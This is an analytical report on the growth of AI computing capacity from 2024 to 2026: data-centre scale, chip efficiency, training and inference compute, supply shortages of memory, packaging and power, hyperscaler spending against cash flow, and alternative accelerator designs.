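In Epoch AI's records, the largest single data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s.

Computing that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Power capacity at the largest site has doubled about every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing per watt therefore rose about 43% a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3).

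That 43% is imprecise because it is sensitive to rounding in the doubling times. The gain would be 26% if the true doubling times were 7.5 and 9.5 months, and 63% if they were 6.5 and 10.5 months. Also, the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity.

OpenAI's data centres suggest a somewhat smaller gain. Epoch AI found that the company tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, which implies that compute per watt rose by about a third a year. The sales table gives a lower figure for an earlier period, before Blackwell reached the market. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, the average rated power of Nvidia's and Google's chips fell from about 1,120 to 830 watts per H100-equivalent, a gain of 22% a year in dense 8-bit compute per watt.

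Efficiency gains have slowed the growth in AI chips' electricity use but have not come close to stopping it. If efficiency improves by 22% to 43% a year while compute sales grow 2.5 times a year, the chips' total power would still have to grow between 1.75 and 2.05 times a year.

The next gain in computing per watt could be large in some number formats. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s with 1.1 gigawatts of power, or about 640,000 per gigawatt. If a gigawatt can power 256,000 Rubin GPUs, as Bernstein assumes, a Rubin site would have the capacity of about 2.3 million H100s per gigawatt in dense FP8, 3.6 times the New Carlisle figure, but only about 1 million in FP16.

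Publicly announced plans fall short of the seven-month trend. Meta's Hyperion is the largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, but the trend would require about 5 million. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most sites that could rival Hyperion by then should already be under construction. An owner could still exceed the forecast by installing better chips than Epoch AI expects, and some projects may not be public.

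### Whether training compute is still growing fivefold

Information that Anthropic released in December 2026 casts doubt on the trend in training compute. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used under 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some of the models used much less and that better algorithms had produced much of the recent improvement, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

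A reply to that post shows how far off outside estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, Nesov considered a figure four times lower and guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic. The hardware estimate fell only by half, from 50,000 to 25,000 H100s, because each 16-bit operation takes twice as long.

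The disclosure might lower the estimated growth rate somewhat. Among the five largest models at any time, estimated training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If outsiders overestimated compute fourfold for all the recent models but were right about the early ones, the true rise would be 2,500-fold. The growth rate would then be about 3.9 times a year instead of 5, just below Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6. Overestimating every model by the same factor would not change the rate.

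There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Kaplan's statement covers most of one company's models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones could still have used more compute. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, so those developers' models may have needed more compute. Grok 4 would remain near the trend either way.

Fivefold annual growth in training compute describes the years from 2020 to 2025 better than it describes 2026. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Growth at that rate would have required a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026, and no developer has disclosed one. Nesov, a commentator, guesses that Anthropic's next large run, due to start in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷, roughly a quarter of what the trend would imply by then. A secret run could prove that guess wrong.

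The implied hardware gain of 1.4 is less affected by this problem. Researchers usually estimate the cost of a run from the chips and time it needed, so an overestimate of the compute tends to inflate the cost too. Dividing one by the other cancels much of the error.

The figures also suggest that developers aren't building the largest sites only to train larger models. At 40% of 16-bit peak, 25,000 H100s would take about four months to do 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2 could do the same number in about two days if the work spread perfectly across the whole site. Developers also use their chips for experiments and inference, and inference could keep demand growing even if training runs stopped getting larger.

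### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of inference with demand. The supply figure is the number of tokens per second that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion weights that uses about 32 billion of them for each token. These chips, 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

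The calculation uses the roofline model, in which the slower of arithmetic and data movement determines the speed. In this example, a GB200 rack serves requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The model's 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Producing 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 such reads, or 870 milliseconds, regardless of how many users share them. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading the KV cache and 1.5 milliseconds for arithmetic.

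If the rack does arithmetic for one request while it moves data for another, generating one token for each of B users takes the larger of 1.5 × B and 870 + 0.5 × B microseconds. With one user, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens per second. With 870 users, the two times are equal and output reaches about 670,000 tokens per second. Adding users beyond 870 doesn't increase output, because the arithmetic circuits are already fully busy.

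Real systems are slower, so the researchers adjusted their model to fit 111 InferenceX tests of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In the best fit, racks achieve 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This lowered the estimated output per GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens per second, including the gain from having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

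| Input per request, for 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all Blackwell chips (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40. Coding agents often work with long inputs, so as they spread, they can use up capacity much faster than one would expect from the number of output tokens.

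The researchers estimate that this supply is growing 3.4 times a year for a fixed model and input length. Quarterly sales are growing more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, because the supply estimate measures the growing stock of chips. Memory bandwidth is growing faster than both, at 4.1 times a year, but arithmetic becomes the limit in the long run. In Li's later index, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, so 3.4 may be too low for some uses.

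### Whether demand is growing faster

Demand is much harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year, and both appear to include input as well as output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, only about 560 million of the 5 billion are output, far fewer than the chips could produce with short inputs.

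Another estimate assumes that programmers everywhere use AI as heavily as those at two large companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

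If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year. How soon demand reaches supply depends almost entirely on the length of the input. If demand starts at 560 million tokens per second and supply at 20 billion, a shortage is more than three years away. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the upper estimate of demand from programmers is already eight times the supply. The researchers conclude that a shortage is probably near, particularly for agents that work with long inputs, but they call the estimates highly uncertain.

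The demand figures count tokens that Google and other providers actually processed, so the industry must have had enough capacity to serve them. Capacity could grow faster than the supply estimate because the estimate assumes one large model, while providers can switch to smaller models and better software. The tenfold growth therefore shows that use grew much faster than hardware alone would have allowed, but not that people wanted more tokens than providers could sell.

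The supply estimate leaves out the 60% of computing power that isn't Blackwell, which lowers it, but assumes that no Blackwell chips are used for training, which raises it. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than leading private models such as GPT-5.5, so the same chips would produce fewer tokens running those models.

### What purchases reveal about demand

Only prices and rationing can show that buyers want more compute than they can get. By May 2026 Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. The 40% rise in H100 rents by the same month is also good evidence of a shortage, because owners of idle chips would normally lower the rent.

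In a shortage, chip sales measure how much factories can produce. If buyers want 4 million chips and makers can supply only 2.5 million, sales are 2.5 million, and next year's sales growth depends on how much capacity the makers add. The 2.5-fold growth rate could stay the same even if demand doubled or fell by a third.

In a boom, sales can instead exceed what users need. Companies buy chips for the demand they expect in several years, and buyers who fear a shortage may order early or more than they need. Each company may also assume that it will win customers from its rivals, which they can't all do. Chips count in full toward sales when they are sold, even if they later sit idle.

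The compute now on order is large enough to make this a serious possibility. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments to estimate how many accelerators manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. They found that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined. Customers would have to find enough useful work for them to justify paying prices that cover the cost of the chips.

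## Limits on buying more: memory, packaging, electricity and money

Better chips supply only part of the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute sold. The rest comes from spending, which grows about 1.7-fold a year. That growth can continue only while factories can make the extra chips, sites can power them and someone will pay for them. In late 2026, buyers are short of memory, packaging and the newest logic wafers, and the largest buyers have started to spend more than they earn.

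### Memory, packaging and logic

TSMC joins compute dies and high-bandwidth memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory, measured by value, in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic dies.

The estimates work back from chip sales, using die sizes, yields and memory per chip. They also allow for the roughly 16 weeks between making the dies and shipping the finished chip. Many of the inputs are guesses, but the gap between 12% and 90% is too wide for errors in them to explain.

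Most leading-edge wafers go into phones, PCs and networking chips, so an AI company that wants more can outbid those customers. But hardly anyone outside AI uses CoWoS packaging or high-bandwidth memory, so getting more of either requires new production lines.

Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which puts the four designers' more recent share of packaging at 80% to 85%. Memory then became scarce, even though US export controls had removed Chinese buyers from the market. The four designers used nearly all of the memory supply in the second half of 2025. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the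 three, and the lithography machines for them.

By mid-2026 packaging was scarce again. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that supply was also tight for the two newest logic processes, 3 nm and 2 nm. Epoch AI had expected tight supply at 3 nm because Rubin and other new accelerators use that process. If AI designers' use of leading-edge wafers grew by a factor of 1.7 each year and total output stayed flat, their share would rise from 12% to 100% in about four years.

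Higher prices alone will not end the packaging shortage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rise that, on Epoch AI's earlier estimate, would add about $220 to the $6,400 production cost of a B200. That is less than 1% of the selling price, so it would deter few buyers.

New capacity will help more, and packaging lines are fairly quick to add. TSMC could process roughly 14,500 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on the midpoints of estimates used by Epoch AI. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027, with equipment waits of seven to nine months or more. Reaching 200,000 by the end of that year would require capacity to grow about 1.7 times a year.

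At that pace, computing per packaged wafer would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year to keep total compute growing 2.5-fold. Rubin came about 21 months after Blackwell. If the packages are the same size, computing per wafer grew about 2.0-fold a year in dense FP8 but only 1.3-fold in dense FP16, which is less than the 1.5-fold needed. When packaging is scarce, performance per unit of area limits the whole industry's growth.

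Logic factories take longer to build. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张雅琦 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. An additional 3 nm factory in Taiwan will start production in the first half of 2028, and a second one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect about $75 billion on average for 2027, a rise of roughly a fifth. The cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers are increasing their investment much faster.

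### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, which gives about 12 gigawatts, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. That multiplier may be too high, since Bernstein's figures for a Blackwell site imply about 1.95, which would lower the total to around 23 gigawatts. Actual use is lower still, because chips rarely all run at full load.

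Even with better efficiency, the chips' total power would have to roughly double each year to sustain the present growth in compute. Forecasts for electricity supply are far below that. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Growth from 30 to 156 gigawatts in five years would average 39% a year. If computing per watt kept rising 22% to 43% a year, as it has recently, that much power would let compute grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 a year.

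Some analysts think American power supply can grow fast enough. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, reports his view that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year through gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and that chips and memory will be the main limits by 2030. About three-quarters of AI supercomputer capacity is in the United States. At that share, doubling the world's 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 would add about 22 gigawatts in the United States, close to Patel's figure. Doubling it again in 2027 would add another 45 gigawatts there.

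Gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build, Epoch AI (2025) reported. But Epoch AI, which relies on satellite images and permits, counts from when workers begin clearing land. This leaves out the time spent finding a site and waiting for a grid connection, which can take longer than construction. Owners can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site, usually from gas, but they must order the turbines years ahead. According to the summary of Patel's interview, part of the money that large companies are now committing is for turbines and power contracts for 2027 to 2029.

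A site that already has a power connection is therefore valuable, and a buyer can get around the shortage of such sites by using several developers at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres, with 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment in total, that the cloud company Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic. Several developers already had power connections, permits or construction under way, so work could proceed in parallel.

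Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of cloud companies' investment. Alderson, a software engineer who blogs about AI, argues that shortages of power, memory and construction workers cause many of the delays that the press blames on nervous investors. Microsoft's case supports this, since the company had the money but couldn't spend it on time, though one company's $5 billion cut is limited evidence.

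### Spending against cash flow

For most of the boom, the largest cloud companies paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before paying for investments. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, while operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

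That is almost exactly what happened. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and brought in $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. The next table compares Epoch AI's projected dates with free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending). The quarterly figures come from a Chinese news report, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王馨霖, 2026).

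| Company | When spending would overtake cash flow (projected in June 2026) | Free cash flow in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Capital spending overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than the trends implied. Part of Alphabet's shortfall is temporary, because its figure includes a $5.2 billion fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPUs to sell. But the gap has also widened faster than the trends implied across the industry. For the four companies in the table, cash capital spending rose 108% in a year while operating cash flow rose 10.4%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026).

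The need for outside money would grow quickly. The five companies bring in about $720 billion a year. If their spending starts at that level and keeps growing 70% a year while the amount they bring in keeps growing 23%, the annual shortfall would be about $340 billion after one year, $1 trillion after two and $2.2 trillion after three. The companies could borrow to cover the first shortfall, but it is hard to see who would cover the third.

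So far they have covered it partly by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over the nine months. In the third quarter Alphabet also raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion in debt. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, but Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, points out that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. Investors have begun to hesitate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30, partly because of worry about this spending.

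AI developers depend on outside money even more. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy over a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

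The terms of the loans make that conclusion less reassuring. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt has an interest rate of 5.75%. Lenders wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and ranks behind the claims of Anthropic's other lenders. Google gives similar support for the data centres. Most investors were therefore relying on the credit of Broadcom and Google, which can't guarantee unlimited amounts. The investors describe the deal as the first of a series meant to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt that the Anthropic loans imply, that would come to about $900 billion.

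Rising revenue is the best argument that this can continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Microsoft also has $677 billion in signed customer contracts that it has not yet booked as revenue.

Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, however, estimates that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI investment. The estimate predates most of Anthropic's rise, so the share is probably higher now. It also compares one year's revenue with spending on equipment that lasts several years. Still, even doubled cloud revenue may not cover the investment if the cost of providing the services doubles too. Operating cash flow is therefore the more important figure, and its growth slowed in the same quarter that cloud revenue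 surged.

While memory is scarce, part of each extra dollar goes to higher prices, so spending grows faster than the number of chips. The same money will buy more once new factories open, but that may happen just as the companies find it hardest to raise money. S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including these five, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only around 2029.

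### How long a training run can usefully last

Developers can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 models and found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This can't continue indefinitely, because a developer that starts early is stuck with the chips and methods available then.

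Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date. If the developer starts L years before it, the useful training is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

where g is the combined rate at which hardware and algorithms improve. The first factor rises with a longer run, and the second falls because the run uses older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

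Exceeding this limit does little harm. By the same formula, a 12-month run achieves 94% of the best result. A six-month run also achieves 94%, with 30% less time on the chips than the optimal run. The last few months before the optimum add very little, which gives developers a reason to stop lengthening runs well before 2027.

Hardware progress has little effect on this calculation. The best length would rise only to about 11 months if chips stopped improving, but it would fall below six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

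If training runs stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with better chips or more of them. Chip improvement is hard to speed up, so developers would have to use more chips for each run, either by building larger sites or by spreading the work across several. Both options would run into the limits on components, power and money.

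### The projection of a two-million-chip system in 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) projects the growth of the leading systems since 2019 forward to June 2030. The leading system at the time was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company. The last column below shows what a site with the projected power would contain if it were filled with Rubin racks, using Bernstein's figures for cost and power per rack.

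| | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2030 | 9 GW of Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 2 million | 2.3 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $200 billion | $290 billion |
| Power | 0.3 GW | 9 GW | 9 GW |
| Dense 16-bit FLOP/s | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² | 0.9 × 10²² |

Rubin already offers the projected number of chips per gigawatt, but the hardware would cost about 45% more than projected and deliver less than half the projected 16-bit speed. In dense FP8, the same racks would reach 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. Whether chips are on course for 2030 depends on whether developers still need 16-bit arithmetic by then.

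Pilz and colleagues thought chip production and investment could probably meet the projection. They doubted that enough power would be available, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much. They suggested that companies could divide a training run among several sites if one site can't get enough power.

Sites built since then have stayed ahead of the trend. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the largest system in November 2026 would have about 0.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, has about 1.5 × 10²¹, assuming it uses Hopper and Blackwell chips. Power has also grown faster than projected. Doubling every year implied about 0.6 gigawatts in March 2026, when the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle led Epoch AI's list. That site has 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions'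 account of Epoch AI's data. If the record kept doubling every ten months from that level, it would pass 9 gigawatts in late 2028.

Announced plans are less ambitious than that. Meta's Hyperion is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If it used Blackwell chips, it would reach about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, ahead of the roughly 2.7 × 10²¹ that the projection's trend would require by then. But H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so if Meta filled the site with Rubin chips, the same 3.7 million would provide only about 1.7 × 10²¹ at 16 bits, well behind the trend. Either way, meeting the projection for 2030 would require computing speed to at least double every year after Hyperion opens, and no site on the list comes close to 2 × 10²².

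### Slower growth if spending levels off

If spending on chips levels off, the compute that companies buy will grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar. If spending keeps growing but more slowly than before, compute growth will also slow, though by less.

Stock analysts already expect something like this. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying near that level until 2030. The last two columns of the next table multiply each year's growth in spending by two possible rates of improvement in price-performance, the recent 49% a year and a slower 20%.

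| Year | Spending (trillions of dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought, at 49% | Growth in compute bought, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.78 | 1.9× | 2.8× | 2.2× |
| 2027 | 1.1 | 1.4× | 2.1× | 1.7× |
| 2028 | 1.2 | 1.1× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 2029 | 1.1 | 0.9× | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| 2030 | 1.2 | 1.1× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

On these assumptions, companies would buy 7.6 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026 if chips kept improving at 49% a year, and 3.2 times as much at 20%. At the recent 2.5-fold pace it would be 39 times. The rate at which chips improve per dollar, which now accounts for less than half the growth, would account for almost all of it. (The small dip in 2029 may come from rounding.)

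The calculation assumes that accelerators keep the same share of capital spending and that all large buyers behave like the cloud companies. It leaves out inflation, which would lower the totals by roughly a tenth. It also assumes that price-performance doesn't depend on spending. If sales stopped growing, Nvidia might cut prices, which would help buyers, or chip designers might have less money for research, which would slow improvement.

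Training runs could avoid the slowdown for a while by continuing to take a larger share of the world's chips. But if the world's total compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in the largest run would raise its share from about 1% to 100% in less than four years. Frontier developers don't own most of the world's compute, as Epoch AI points out, so they would have to buy or rent it from others.

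The weakest assumption is that spending will level off. Analysts have consistently forecast too little. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to figures compiled by Reuters and cited by The Next Web (2026). Since that forecast rose by half within the year, their figures for 2029 are weak evidence of a plateau. The forecasts may flatten several years ahead only because few analysts have tried to forecast that far.

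The companies plan to keep increasing their spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive thinks the cloud business can grow over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet has signed commitments for $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned investment for 2026. These contracts make a sudden stop in spending unlikely in 2027, but they are spread over several years, so they don't guarantee that spending will grow after that.

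The slowdown would look less likely if operating cash flow grew by 50% or more a year, since the companies could then pay for continued growth themselves. It would also look less likely if lenders funded AI developers on a large scale without guarantees from firms like Broadcom, or if price-performance grew much faster than 49% for longer than one change of generation. Spending well above $1.2 trillion in 2028 would refute the consensus path. If cash flow instead keeps growing at about 10% a year, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the slowdown could arrive before 2028.

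## Different chips and better algorithms as substitutes

If spending on chips levels off, developers will have more reason to look for other ways to get the same results. They could buy chips with a different design, intended to do more with the same silicon and power, or use algorithms that need fewer operations. So far, the measured gains from algorithms are much larger.

### Chips for one type of model

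A GPU can run almost any program, but this flexibility takes silicon and power. A GPU needs circuits that schedule instructions and large stores for intermediate values, and many GPUs also have circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't use. A chip that runs only one type of AI model can leave much of this out and use the space for more arithmetic circuits or memory. Etched, the start-up that criticised GPUs for stagnating, is pursuing this approach.

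*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tries to distinguish the gains of specialisation from those of newer manufacturing. It describes Galileo, an AI chip designed for an old 12 nm process, and concludes that such a chip could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use newer processes. The result comes from modelling and simulation, not a working chip.

The article also estimates what a newer process alone would add. For language models, it attributes 64% of running time to work limited by arithmetic, 26% to work limited by memory bandwidth and 10% to work limited by delays. Moving the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm, with the die size unchanged, would speed up the arithmetic 14.5-fold. If it also sped up the delay-limited work about 2.6-fold, one of several values the article considers, then

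speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Memory-limited work would keep the speedup below 4 even if everything else took no time. But the calculation holds memory bandwidth constant, and chipmakers usually add faster memory when they move to a new process. Rubin has almost six times the H100's bandwidth. The 2.9 therefore understates the practical disadvantage of a well-designed chip on an old process.

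Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, makes the theoretical case against narrow specialisation. Suppose a designer gives a share x of a chip to specialised circuits that are R times as efficient as programmable ones. Let S be the share of the work where more computing keeps improving the result, such as running a larger model. Lu assumes that this share must stay on programmable circuits, because developers keep changing how they do it. The running time is then

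T = (1 − S)/(1 + (R − 1)x) + S/(1 − x)

If S is 0.5 and R is 10, the best choice is to specialise a sixth of the chip, which cuts running time by 20%. As S grows, specialised circuits take up space needed for more important work. They are worth including only if R is greater than 1/(1 − S), which is 10 when S is 0.9 and 20 when S is 0.95.

Lu offers no measurements, and the result depends largely on the assumption about programmable circuits. Etched assumes the opposite, that today's main type of language model will last long enough to justify building it into silicon. *Defying Moore* puts typical chip development time at about 18 months, and the buyer then needs several years of use to recover the cost. A specialised chip is a good investment only if the type of model it runs stays popular throughout.

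Google's TPUs are a less risky kind of specialisation because, as Lu points out, Google designed them for matrix arithmetic in general and not for one particular model. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's and Google's combined sales grew 2.5-fold a year from the third quarter of 2024, TPUs would make up almost a third of the total. Shipments on this scale show that large buyers will use chips other than GPUs. They are weaker evidence that the TPU design is better, because TPUs' low procurement cost may come mostly from avoiding a profit margin like Nvidia's.

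### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

A GPU generates tokens slowly partly because it must keep fetching the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, instead keep the weights in SRAM on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits, so data travels a much shorter distance. Cerebras makes a wafer-scale chip, which uses nearly a whole wafer as one processor instead of cutting it into dies, so signals between the processor's parts never have to leave the silicon.

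Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, list the memory of each design. The last row below divides capacity by bandwidth.

| | Nvidia H100 | Groq chip | Cerebras CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the weights | 80 GB of HBM | 0.23 GB of SRAM | 44 GB of SRAM |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 80 | 21,000 |
| Time to read all of it once | 24 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds | 0.002 milliseconds |

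The drawback of on-chip memory is its small capacity. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. That fits on two H100s but needs four Cerebras wafers or about 600 Groq chips. Splitting a model among hundreds of chips brings back the communication delays that on-chip memory was supposed to avoid. New manufacturing processes won't help much, because SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 7 nm generation.

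These designs also don't offer more peak computing per unit of silicon. Golden and colleagues found that, for the same area, the CS-3 roughly matches the H100's peak speed, while SambaNova's SN-40 reaches 40% of it and Groq's chip 11%. But they used 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, twice its dense FP16 peak. If the SambaNova and Groq figures are dense 16-bit peaks, those shares should be about 80% and 22%. On-chip memory is appealing because it keeps the arithmetic circuits supplied with data.

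### Eight accelerators compared

Golden and colleagues, at Harvard and Meta, compared eight accelerators in April 2026: the A100, the H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first Gaudi, and chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. They measured how long each took to produce a token with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, when serving few requests at once. They also recorded the power six of the eight used while running the model and while idle.

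| | Speed per token (H100 = 1) | Power during decode (% of rated power) | Idle power (% of rated power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 50–60 | 20 |
| SambaNova | 2.1 | 75 | 40 |
| Groq | 3.3 | not given | not given |
| Cerebras | 4.4 | 100 | 80 |

Cerebras's CS-3 was the fastest, but it produced tokens only 4.4 times as fast as the H100 despite having about 6,300 times the memory bandwidth. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, other delays presumably limit speed, as they do on GPUs running small batches.

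The study's best-known finding is that the best platform depends on batch size, sequence length and model size. This finding comes from a performance model based on hardware specifications, because the study's Cerebras and Groq machines couldn't vary the batch size. For Llama-3.1-70B with 128,000 tokens, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy per token when serving few users. With larger batches, the H100, MI300X, TPU and SambaNova chips became better choices. For a model with 405 billion weights, the H100 and MI300X were competitive with Cerebras even when serving a single user. Groq's chip was among the best at decode only if the time its chips spent communicating was excluded.

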